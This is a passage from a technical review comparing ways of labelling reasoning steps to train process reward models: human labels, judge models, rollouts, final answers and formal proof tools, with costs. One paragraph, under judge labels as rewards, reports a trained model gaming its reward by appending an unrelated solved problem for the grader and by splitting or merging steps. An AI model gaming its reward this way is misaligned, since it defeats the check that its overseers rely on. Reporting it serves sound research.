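Here $e$ is the share of steps the PRM gets wrong, $d$ is the share on which it disagrees with its training labels, and $\alpha$ is the share of those labels that are wrong. The term $\rho$ is the share of steps for which the PRM too often gives similar steps a different verdict, and $c'$ is larger when more of the wrongly labelled steps lie close to correctly labelled ones. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $c' = 0.65$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $d = 0.15$, a PRM that meets the theorem's conditions would be wrong on at most about 14% of steps, even though 20% of its training labels were wrong.

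The proof assumes that similar steps have the same true label, which is a strong assumption in mathematics. For example, "20 − 12 = 8" and "20 − 12 = 6" differ by one character, but only the first is correct. Chan and colleagues had no expert labels to check the assumption against, so the theorem shows how a PRM could beat its judge but doesn't establish why any particular PRM did.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives more direct evidence about scattered mistakes. Besides their main judge, Qwen3-32B, they tried Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model they trained the PRM from. The table gives the PRM's F1 on ProcessBench.

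| Judge | One judgment per solution | Vote over 16 judgments of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | 67.5 |

For both judges, voting improved the PRM more than switching judges did, and votes from the smaller judge gave a better PRM than single judgments from the larger one. The differences are small, and each is probably based on one training run, but the pattern is the same in both rows.

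Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated attempts makes its labels more accurate on steps it usually gets right, but less accurate on steps it usually gets wrong. If the judge is right about a step 70% of the time, a majority of 15 independent attempts is right 95% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time.

### Using human labels to filter a judge

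The same kind of filter works with human labels instead of rollouts. Khalifa and colleagues used it to choose the 1,000 model-written checks for their PRM, ThinkPRM. The judge checked each PRM800K solution up to four times, and the researchers kept only checks that matched the human label on every step and were not very long. *R-PRM* used the same idea on a larger scale, again with a stronger model's explanations and PRM800K's labels.

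The judge writes all the text used to train the PRM, and the human labels serve only to filter it. This helps explain why training with about 8,000 labels could work better than training on all of PRM800K, since the base model could already reason about mathematics and mostly needed to learn to give a clear verdict and stop.

Filtering the judge's checks by step labels worked better than filtering them by final answers. Khalifa and colleagues made a second training set by keeping every check whose last verdict matched the correctness of the solution's answer. This set had 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the step filter, but the PRM trained on it was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions.

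ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics than the ordinary PRM trained on the same human labels. It led by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, which amounts to about seven questions and nine problems.

The filter keeps a check only if every verdict in it matches the human label. If the judge matches the label on 90% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it will match on all eight steps of a solution about 43% of the time. The filter is therefore more likely to remove checks of long or difficult solutions. Errors that the judge never finds don't appear in the training data. A check that passes the filter can also give a bad reason for a correct verdict, since nobody labelled the reasons.

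In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych object more broadly that these methods need human step labels to begin with, which most subjects lack. Khalifa and colleagues suggest rollout labels as a substitute.

### Giving the judge something to check against

Rizvi and colleagues instead give the judge a worked reference solution. For each step, the judge first lists the relevant parts of the problem and the reference, then explains its verdict and names any error. A step may correspond to several reference steps or to none, so a solution can take a different route from the reference. In the pen problem, the judge would match "20 − 12 = 6" with the reference step "20 − 12 = 8" and see the mistake without solving anything itself.

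This makes it possible to use a small judge. In the main experiments, Llama 3 8B wrote the solutions, judged them and served as the base for the PRM. When choosing among 20 answers, the PRM was right on 80.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 79.7% for an ORM trained on the same solutions. The figures were 34.9% and 33.4% on a question-answering set that requires combining several facts, and 20.9% and 20.2% on MATH, where a majority vote did better than both at 23.4%. The step labels added little in this test, as one would expect from best-of-N. Rizvi and colleagues also report that their PRM generalised to ProcessBench with about 16% as many training samples as the PRMs they compared it with.

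Even a final answer alone can help a judge. Rahman and colleagues raised the PRM's F1 from 63.9 to 66.4 by showing it to the judge, slightly less than voting did. A worked solution also gives the judge intermediate results to compare. But the labels then depend on the reference answer or solution being right, and Rizvi and colleagues tested only clean references.

A judge can also run code. In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), QwQ-32B explains whether a step is right, writes a short Python program to test it, and reads the program's output before giving a verdict. If the output contradicts the explanation, the model can revise its assessment. This should work well for arithmetic slips such as 20 − 12 = 6. It helps less when a solution is based on a misreading of the problem, because the program can correctly compute the wrong quantity.

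Zhao and colleagues then compared the verdicts with rollout labels and discarded every solution with at least one disagreement. This removed about 51% of the data, leaving 23,000 examples, all from MATH. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM writes and runs the same kind of check. When it averaged several checks per step, it scored higher on ProcessBench than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM. A PRM trained on the same labels to answer yes or no directly did much worse, so much of the gain came from the written checks rather than the labels.

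### Judge labels as rewards

Rahman and colleagues also used the PRMs they trained on voted labels to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, basing each solution's reward on the PRM's overall verdict. With a PRM that writes out its reasoning, the trained model averaged 47.4% on six test sets, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers. Two thirds of this lead came from three small competition sets. On the other three, the lead was between 1.7 and 2.7 points.

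The model learned to exploit the reward in several ways. Before the team added strict formatting rules, it appended an unrelated problem with a correct solution, and the PRM graded that problem instead of the assigned one. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another formula, it put everything into one step, as did a model trained by Gadetsky and colleagues. These failures come at least partly from how the team calculated the reward, so better labels alone would probably not prevent them.

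### Judges outside mathematics

The case for labeling with a judge model is strongest where experts are scarce and steps are hard to label by other means, but the judge's labels are also hardest to check in those areas.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. QwQ-32B, which was given the correct answers, judged 109,664 steps from about 32,000 attempts. It was told to reject a step unless the step made a verifiable contribution and relied on the retrieved documents instead of the model's own knowledge. Unlike most PRM projects in mathematics, *PRO-Step* kept the steps after an error, because a model can recover from a bad search by trying a better one.

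Claude Opus 4.7 judged 500 of the steps under the same instructions to check the labels. The two models agreed on 81% of them, but agreement depended heavily on the type of step.

| Type of step | Steps checked | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The agreement is high where the judge could compare a step with the known answer, but hardly better than chance on reasoning steps. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of deciding whether a thought adds useful information. The low agreement did little harm in their project because separate reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of the training data. But these figures compare two models, which may make the same mistakes. Team members checked only 50 attempts themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. The paper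 does not break that figure down by step type.

The resulting PRM improved the search model, though not reliably. The trained model answered 34.5% of questions exactly right with the PRM's scores and 32.7% without them. Giving the scores more weight lowered accuracy, to 31.4% at one setting and 33.4% at a higher one. PRMs from other sources did worse in a separate test of choosing among answers. The Qwen team's mathematics PRM often did worse than a majority vote, and its results got worse when it had more answers to choose from. It could assess whether an argument was coherent, but not whether the documents supported it.

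Chan and colleagues combined judges and rollouts to label reasoning steps in answers to questions about genes, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Few people can label these steps, and a wrong explanation could lead researchers to run useless experiments. Qwen3-32B judged each step under three prompts, which all included the true answer but gave different amounts of background information. Three smaller models supplied rollouts, and a majority vote decided the label.

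When the PRM chose among eight answers, training it on labels from all these sources gave an average F1 of 68.5 on the final answers, compared with 66.9 for labels from one of the judge prompts. The team then selected 100,000 of the 351,000 training solutions, aiming to balance steps on which the labellers agreed and disagreed, and taking into account how much they agreed on similar steps. On a type of cell that was not in the training data, training on this subset gave a score of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for the full set and about 57.5 for PRM800K.

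That last gap mainly shows that mathematics labels transfer poorly to biology. The subset's half-point advantage is less certain, because the full set did better when another model wrote the answers (70.6 against 68.4 to 69.7). All of these tests are best-of-8, so they don't show whether the PRM can find a false step in a biological explanation.

### Stronger judges

Human labels beat judge labels in the Qwen team's comparison, but the judge located only 38.7% of the errors in OlympiadBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, already available at the time, located 80.2% and also accepted more of the correct solutions. Its average F1 was 87.9, compared with 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o, which scored about the same as the Qwen team's judge. The advantage seems to come from training models to reason at length, which lets them work through a step before judging it.

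PRMs trained with the help of such judges, like the one that reached 75.0 with labels from QwQ-32B, now clearly beat the original PRM800K model on ProcessBench. The PRM from Zhao and colleagues scored even higher with repeated checks. Part of this progress comes from changes other than the labels, because newer PRMs start from better base models and many write out their reasoning. PRMs that use human labels, such as *R-PRM*, have gained from the same changes. None of these comparisons involves training the same model separately on a strong judge's labels and on human labels for the same solutions.

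The harder test *Hard2Verify* is now more informative for the strongest models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) prompted several models to judge each step of the test's solutions. It reports a balanced F1 over all steps, so its scores are not comparable with the first-error scores on the same test. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.4, and the other open models scored lower, down to about 50. With roughly 200 solutions in the test, gaps of one or two points mean little, but GPT-5.4's 10-point lead is too large to dismiss.

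A developer who needs labels for olympiad-level work therefore still has to choose the judge carefully, using human labels, because these scores measure agreement with people. Using several judges can help. *Reasoning Jury* reports that combining models mostly improves recall, where a single lenient judge is weakest.

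## Can rollout labels be cleaned until they match human ones?

PRMs trained on cleaned rollout labels now match those trained on PRM800K in average ProcessBench F1, but not on hard problems. They reject between 38% and 52% of correct olympiad-level solutions, compared with about 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. Some of the methods below repair the rollout labels and others do without step labels, but none needs a judge much stronger than the model it trains.

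### Choosing problems the completer can solve

Ding and colleagues found that rollout labels are most accurate on problems the completer usually solves, and that the remaining mistakes tend to place the error slightly too late. They based a training method on these measurements.

Their first completer, a Qwen math model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems. Its success rate on a problem is the share of solutions that reach the right answer, and the team keeps only problems with a high success rate. They add solutions with the right answer to the training set and mark every step correct. They run rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer, eight from each step, which also saves a lot of computing.

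The hard rule would mark every step correct up to the first one with no successful rollout. Ding and colleagues soften the labels of the two steps just before that one:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{s},\ 1\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of rollouts from step $t$ that succeed, and $s$ is the completer's success rate on the whole problem. Earlier steps keep the label 1.

Suppose the completer solves Maya's pen problem 80% of the time. Of eight rollouts from each step, seven succeed from step 1, two from the wrong step 2, and none from step 3. The hard rule labels the steps 1, 1 and 0, which puts the error at step 3 instead of step 2. With softened labels, step 1 gets 0.875 ÷ 0.8, capped at 1, and step 2 gets 0.25 ÷ 0.8, or 0.31, so the wrong step is no longer labeled as fully correct.

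The division makes labels from different completers comparable. A weaker completer that solves the problem 40% of the time might succeed only 12.5% of the time from step 2, but 0.125 ÷ 0.4 is also 0.31. This mattered when the team added 97,000 solutions labelled by two other completers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The PRM trained on the first 101,000 solutions averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on all 197,000 averaged 59.1. A PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 56.5. Ding and colleagues took that score from earlier work instead of training both PRMs in the same set-up. On best-of-8, the PRM trained on the larger set scored 70.1%, the PRM800K one scored 69.3%, and a majority vote scored 68.7%.

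Most of the gain that Ding and colleagues saw probably came from the choice of problems, solutions and completers rather than from the softened labels. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the softening and the division to the existing *Math-Shepherd* solutions, using an older completer. Their PRM averaged 29.1, compared with 27.8 for one trained from the same base model on the original rollout labels.

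### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues tried to fix the labels of wrong steps that rollouts mark as correct. They first labelled 128,000 solutions by Qwen models, about a million steps, using the hard rule and eight rollouts per step. A judge then read each successful rollout and decided whether it had reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counted as a failure for that step.

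In the pen problem, a rollout that continues from step 2 with "wait, 20 − 12 is 8" would no longer count as a success for that step. If both successful rollouts do this, the step has no successes left and its label becomes 0. The judge might miss a rollout that divides 8 by 2 without mentioning the correction.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is poor at finding errors unaided, with a ProcessBench F1 of 32.6. It can still do this task because the rollout has already found and corrected the error, so the judge only has to detect the correction.

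Xie and colleagues checked the labels against human ones from the PRM800K test set. Cleaning raised agreement from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer they used to make the training data, and from 61.0% to 68.2% for the general-purpose model of the same size. Roughly three labels in ten still differed from the human ones, although PRM800K's strict rules account for some of the disagreement.

Discounting rollouts can only turn positive labels into negative ones. It does nothing for a correct step from which every rollout failed, so a second stage revises labels during training. After training a first PRM, the team compared its score $r$ for each step with the step's label $y$ and replaced the label wherever the two were far apart:

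$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a correct step is labeled 0 but the PRM scores it 0.8, its new label is 0.8. The team trained the PRM on the revised labels and repeated the procedure, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label when they disagree strongly. Xie and colleagues argue that it is, because few wrong labels remain after the first stage, but their own check found 69% agreement, which doesn't support that. A better explanation is that many of the remaining mistakes are scattered, so a PRM can improve on its labels just as it can improve on a judge's.

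The average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. In one solution, a step in factoring 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

The 27-point gain looks larger partly because it started from a low score. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on far more uncleaned rollout labels, had averaged about 40. Xie and colleagues also drew some of their training problems from PRM800K and from MATH-500, which is normally kept for testing. Their PRM may therefore have trained on some of the problems in ProcessBench, an advantage that the PRM800K model did not have.

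Xie and colleagues built their PRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model behind the PRM800K result, but they did not train a PRM on human labels to compare on the same base model. When their PRM chose the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, cleaning the labels raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

### What the averages hide

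Each cell in the table splits a ProcessBench result into its two parts, the percentage of first errors located followed by the percentage of correct solutions passed.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Ding and colleagues, 197,000 solutions | 72.9 / 90.7 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 37.8 / 53.1 |
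| Xie and colleagues, after both stages | 65.5 / 95.1 | 55.2 / 79.8 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 |

On grade-school problems, both cleaned sets produced clearly better PRMs than the human labels did. On OlympiadBench, the PRM from Ding and colleagues located 292 of the 661 errors, 56 more than the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. But it also raised false alarms on 177 of the 339 correct solutions, compared with 43 for the human-trained PRM. The PRM from Xie and colleagues located almost exactly as many errors as the human-trained PRM but raised three times as many false alarms.

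If every solution counts equally, instead of every problem set, the 197,000-solution PRM scores only slightly higher than the human-trained one, 55.2 to 54.4. The 101,000-solution PRM (53.8) and the one from Xie and colleagues (53.7) score slightly lower than the human-trained PRM.

Neither cleaning method does much to reduce false alarms on hard problems. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on uncleaned rollouts, passed 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, not far below the 47.8% for Ding and colleagues. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the pass rate was 60.1% before cleaning, 61.2% after the first stage and 60.5% after the second, so the whole improvement on this set came from locating more errors. The second stage was meant to recover correct steps that rollouts had marked wrong, and it did help on Omni-MATH, where it raised the pass rate from 55.7% to 61.9%.

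A fair test of the labels would set each PRM's cut-off score so that their false alarm rates match, then compare how many errors each one locates. For now, the PRM trained on human labels is the better choice for checking olympiad-level solutions, unless false alarms do little harm.

### Getting more from the same labels

Improving the evaluator, as well as the labels, may help. In *STEPWISER* (2025), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier and a reasoning judge on the same rollout labels. The classifier outputs a verdict on each step directly, while the judge writes an analysis of the step first. They trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the rollout label and 0 when it didn't.

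The team first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to divide its solutions into coherent steps. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, which leaves a judge with little to check. The new division cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing the model's accuracy. The team then ran 16 rollouts for each step.

Xiong and colleagues compared three ways of turning the rollouts into labels. The first is the hard rule. The second divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and labels the step correct if the ratio is above 0.7. In the pen problem, the rate falls from 0.875 after step 1 to 0.25 after step 2. The ratio is 0.29, so this method labels step 2 wrong, though the hard rule would not. The third adds the success rate after the step to a weighted measure of how much the step changed the chance that at least one of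 four attempts would succeed. The table gives the average ProcessBench F1.

| How rollouts become labels | Classifier | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Any success counts | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Success rate plus progress | 39.7 | 61.9 |

Changing the evaluator type affected scores far more than changing the labels. With the third kind of label, the reasoning judge scored 22 points higher than the classifier, and a majority vote over eight judgments raised the judge's score to 64.1. Labels based on progress raised the judge's score by seven or eight points but barely raised the classifier's. Comparing label sources only with direct-scoring PRMs can therefore miss differences that a better learner would benefit from.

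The written analysis, balanced training data and reinforcement learning all improved the judge. With ratio labels, its F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9 when it gave its verdict without an analysis. The F1 fell by the same amount when the team stopped removing surplus positive examples, because the judge learned to approve too much. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 36.2 with reinforcement learning and 23.1 when it instead imitated a fixed set of its own successful judgments.

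The judge also helped a 7-billion-parameter model solve problems. The model wrote each solution piece by piece, and whenever the judge rejected a piece, the model tried again, up to five times. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0% with the best judge, and to 76.9% with the best classifier.

The main comparison in *STEPWISER* includes no evaluator trained on human labels. Comparing its score of 61.9 with the 56.5 from PRM800K would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the written analysis. *R-PRM*, which also reasons before judging but used human labels, scored up to 65.2. The two projects differ in other ways, but these scores are not evidence that rollout labels are better than human ones for a reasoning judge.

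### Learning where the error is from the final answer

Jia and colleagues drop rollouts. Each training solution is labeled only by whether it reached the right answer, and the PRM must learn from these labels which steps are wrong. This can work because correct steps also occur in correct solutions. Step 1 of the pen problem, 4 × 3 = 12, appears in both right and wrong solutions, so a PRM that marks it as an error will make bad predictions about the right ones. The statement 20 − 12 = 6 appears almost only in wrong solutions.

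For each step $t$, the PRM outputs $p_t$, the probability that the solution up to that point contains an error. Training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the final-answer label:

$$P = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with high error probabilities get more weight, so one bad step can give the whole solution a high error probability. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight they get. Suppose the PRM gives the three steps of the pen solution error probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.95. The third is high because the error from the second step is still in the solution. The plain average is 0.64, while $P$ is 0.80 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.95 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

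When the team used only the highest step probability, which seems natural because a solution is wrong if any part of it is wrong, the PRM turned into an outcome reward model. It gave almost every early step a probability near zero, so its score depended almost entirely on the last step, where the whole solution is visible. Spreading some of the weight over every step prevents this.

Jia and colleagues prove that with a small enough $\alpha$, the PRM with the lowest expected loss is the one that labels every step correctly. The proof assumes that a solution is labeled wrong exactly when it contains an error, which isn't true when bad reasoning reaches the right answer. It also assumes that no kind of correct step is overwhelmingly more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. In practice, very small values of $\alpha$ worked less well because training concentrated on a single step. They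 chose $\alpha = 1$ using the MATH part of ProcessBench.

The PRM averaged 40.2 when trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions using only final answers, compared with 27.8 when the same base model was trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. Final answers were therefore better training material than these rollout labels, at least with this objective. The comparison left out *FreePRM*, which had reached 53.0 from the same material.

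The PRM fails in the opposite way from those trained on cleaned rollouts. On OlympiadBench it accepted 86.1% of correct solutions, about as many as the PRM trained on PRM800K, but located only 15.4% of the errors. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still falls short of human step labels.

Their most informative experiment does use human labels. They trained Qwen3-4B in two ways on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with an error. One PRM learned from the labels on each step, while the other learned only whether each solution contained an error. The second averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the first, whose score the paper shows only in a chart.

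The comparison is fair because both PRMs used the same base model and the same solutions, but both also depended on people who had read the steps. It suggests that marking where the error is adds little once the PRM has reliable labels for whether a solution contains one. Labellers would still have to find an error to reject a solution, so not marking its position might save them little work.

In the same set-up, the team imitated wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled "correct". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so such cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3. The two experiments also used different base models and different solutions, and the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K may be better training material.

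The method also worked outside mathematics, on a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and physics. Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 46.0 when trained only on whether a solution contained an error, compared with 49.5 with the dataset's step labels. Both versions flagged errors in more than 60% of the correct solutions.

### Training without any labels

The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without labels uses even less information, since it never sees the final answers. Its only guide is the probability that a language model gives to a plus or a minus sign after each step, $p_t^+$ or $p_t^-$. The score for an error at step $j$ is

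$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model assigns a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 after the three steps of the pen solution. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. The remaining 0.18 is the probability that the solution has no errors. Step 2 is therefore the most likely location of the first error.

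Scoring many solutions together improves these judgments, but the joint score can be very high just because every solution has the same verdict, such as "no errors". This happens because a language model assigns high probability to repeated patterns. The team added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the guesses are "wrong from the first step" or "no errors". A second term kept the PRM from becoming certain too early. When this term was too weak, the PRM's guesses became almost fixed by step 400 of the 1,000 training steps.

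The resulting F1 scores were 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. On OlympiadBench, the PRM located 35% of the errors, about the same as the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels, but accepted only 55% of the correct solutions. Xie and colleagues got a similar result from a million rollout labels.

The team's human-label PRM, built on the same base model, has no ProcessBench score to compare with these. The unlabelled PRM's training also relied partly on human input, because a PRM trained on human labels had helped select the PRM800K solutions. The unlabelled PRM might have learned less from randomly chosen solutions.

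The PRM helped weak models most. With 256 candidate answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a search guided by the PRM beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. With larger models, the vote was hard to beat.

### Step labels from proof tools

Formal tools can provide labels without the noise of rollouts if the problem is written in a language they can check. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) presents FoVer, which uses such tools to label individual steps instead of only whole solutions. Its training set, FoVer-40K, combines logic problems checked by the solver Z3 with proofs checked by the theorem prover Isabelle.

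A solver checks a logical step by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the step is false. Given the premises "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", no such case exists for the step "the match is off", so that step follows. The solver does find one for the step "the match is on", so that step doesn't follow. The check needs no known final answer, and the label doesn't depend on whether some model can recover from the mistake.

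A PRM trained on formal steps is difficult to apply to ordinary mathematics because the solutions are written in words and contain different kinds of error. A comparison with PRM800K would therefore test the change of task as well as the source of the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) addresses ordinary language more directly, using step supervision based on the proof language Lean to train verifiers for proofs written in words.

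An earlier project, *Safe* (2025), shows why formal checks of ordinary steps are noisy. Liu, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each step of a solution into a Lean statement, which a second model tried to prove. They used the results to choose among answers, not to train a PRM. Each step ended in one of four states: it needed no check, the translation failed, the proof succeeded, or the translation succeeded but the proof failed.

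A successful proof is good evidence that a step is correct, if the translation means the same thing as the step. A failed proof is much weaker evidence of an error because, although a false step such as 20 − 12 = 6 can't be proved, an attempt to prove a true step can also fail if the translation is wrong or the prover runs out of attempts. Liu and colleagues also found Lean less suited to geometry and combinatorics than to algebra and number theory. They therefore used a small network to score each solution from its whole sequence of states, not from any single state, and combined that score with one from an ordinary PRM.

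## What does each kind of label cost?

Having a person find the first wrong step in a solution costs a few dollars, while rollouts or a judge model can label the same solution for less than a cent. These are rough estimates, since few teams publish what they paid. Some cheap labels make an evaluator worse, so a low price doesn't mean a label is good value.

### Human time

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of PRMs on science and logic problems, provides one of the few published prices for human labels. Annotators earned 12 dollars an hour and took about ten minutes per solution, so one reading cost about 2 dollars. Solutions averaged 13.7 steps, so each step cost about 15 cents. But three people read each solution, and the team discarded about 15% of the solutions, which raised the cost of a usable one to about 7 dollars (3 × 2 ÷ 0.85). That figure excludes training, inspections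 and the extra rounds in which annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons.

At that rate, reading each of PRM800K's 75,000 solutions once would cost about $150,000, or 19 cents a label. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because the problems and the labellers' pay were different.

Harder material takes much longer to label. Pandit and colleagues report 500 hours for *Hard2Verify*, which comes to 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. An accurate price would require *Hard2Verify*'s pay rate, but another project's rate gives a plausible minimum. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) paid teachers at least 20 dollars an hour to find the wrong step in school mathematics. At 20 dollars an hour, each *Hard2Verify* solution would cost 50 dollars to label, and people who can check olympiad proofs probably earn more.

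For written critiques, the best figure comes from McAleese and colleagues, who report a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code, or about 17 dollars at the same assumed rate. This figure doesn't cover CriticGPT training examples, for which a contractor planted a bug and then rated several critiques.

Large projects also pay for supervision. For *MathDebugger* (2025), 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers spent two months looking for errors in mathematics questions and answers, at a cost of about $50,000. Two reviewers checked every label.

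Annotators' time is more useful if they write something that a judge model can reuse. *HaPRL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. One annotator wrote a reference line of reasoning for each of 1,104 questions, which took about a minute and a half per question, or 27.6 hours in total. A judge model then compares every new attempt with the reference, so the annotation time stays the same however many attempts the model makes. Step labels, by contrast, apply only to the solution the annotator read.

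### Computing time

Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that a completer must generate $T \times K$ continuations to run $T$ rollouts from each of $K$ steps. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step therefore requires 80 continuations.

Ding and colleagues used 174.4 GPU-hours to produce their first 101,000 training solutions, or about 6.2 GPU-seconds each. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $350 in total, or 0.35 cents per solution. The cost was low partly because the completer had only 1.5 billion parameters and the team ran no rollouts on solutions with the right answer. The next 97,000 solutions, labelled by larger completers, took 7.4 GPU-seconds each.

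More careful rollout labels can cost far more. Sun, Du and colleagues used two completers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and many more than eight rollouts per step. Building their set of 50,000 labelled steps took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours, or 75 GPU-seconds per step. At the same assumed GPU price, each step cost about 4 cents, more than a quarter of the price of one human reading in *LSR-Ben*.

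*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* compares rollouts with a judge by the number of tokens each generates. Its solutions averaged 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. A rollout starts partway through a solution, so it needs about half that many tokens on average, and eight rollouts per step come to about 22,100 tokens per solution. One critique by QwQ-32B, the reasoning model used as the judge, averaged 1,920 tokens.

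Rollouts use more than eleven times as many tokens as the judge, but the models differ in size. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a token from a 32-billion-parameter judge takes about 4.6 times as much computation as one from a 7-billion-parameter completer. Rollouts with that completer therefore take about 2.5 times as much computation as the judge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, they take about half as much as the judge.

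The table converts these figures to dollars at assumed rates of 20 dollars an hour for the olympiad experts, 2 dollars per GPU-hour, and 50 cents per million tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Label | Work per solution | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person finds the first error (*LSR-Ben*) | 10 minutes | $2 |
| Three people, allowing for discarded solutions (*LSR-Ben*) | 35 minutes | $7 |
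| Experts label olympiad-level steps (*Hard2Verify*) | 2.5 hours | $50 |
| Rollouts from a small completer (Ding and colleagues) | 6.2 GPU-seconds | 0.35 cents |
| One critique by QwQ-32B | 1,920 tokens | 0.1 cents |

Labels from a model judge were already attractive before reasoning models. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with each of three human labellers on 86% or 87% of 116 samples, while the labellers agreed with one another on 88% to 91%. The paper used grade-school problems and a number puzzle, so this is weak evidence about harder work.

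Filtering raises the cost of each usable label. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labelled 165,700 steps with both rollouts and a judge, and threw out a whole solution if the two disagreed on any step. This left 69,400 labels, so each one cost about 2.4 times as much as running both methods on a single step.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

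A PRM needs labels only up to the first wrong step, so a developer can search for that step instead of testing every one. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that finds the step by repeatedly halving the solution.

Suppose an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7. The completer starts from the end of step 4, and at least one rollout succeeds, so the search moves to the second half. Some rollouts from the end of step 6 also succeed, but all those from the end of step 7 fail, which identifies step 7 as the first error. With eight rollouts per check, the three checks take 24 rollouts, while testing all eight steps would take 64. In general, the search needs about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $kM$, where $M$ is the number of steps and $k$ is the number of rollouts per check.

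The practical saving is smaller, because a step-by-step search can also stop at the first failure. Sun, Du and colleagues compared the two searches on 800 wrong solutions. The step-by-step search took 5.3 checks per solution, and halving took 3.3.

Halving also requires every check to be right. If a rollout from the midpoint corrects an earlier mistake, the search moves to the second half and misses that mistake.

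OmegaPRM's larger saving comes from reusing rollouts. When some rollouts from a partial solution succeed and others fail, each failed one is a new wrong solution with its own first error. The method stores these in a tree and searches each one for that error. It favours wrong answers that branch off where most rollouts succeed, much as the PRM800K team favoured convincing wrong answers.

With the same amount of computing, this produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. But many of the examples share an opening, so they contain less information than the same number of separate solutions. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.

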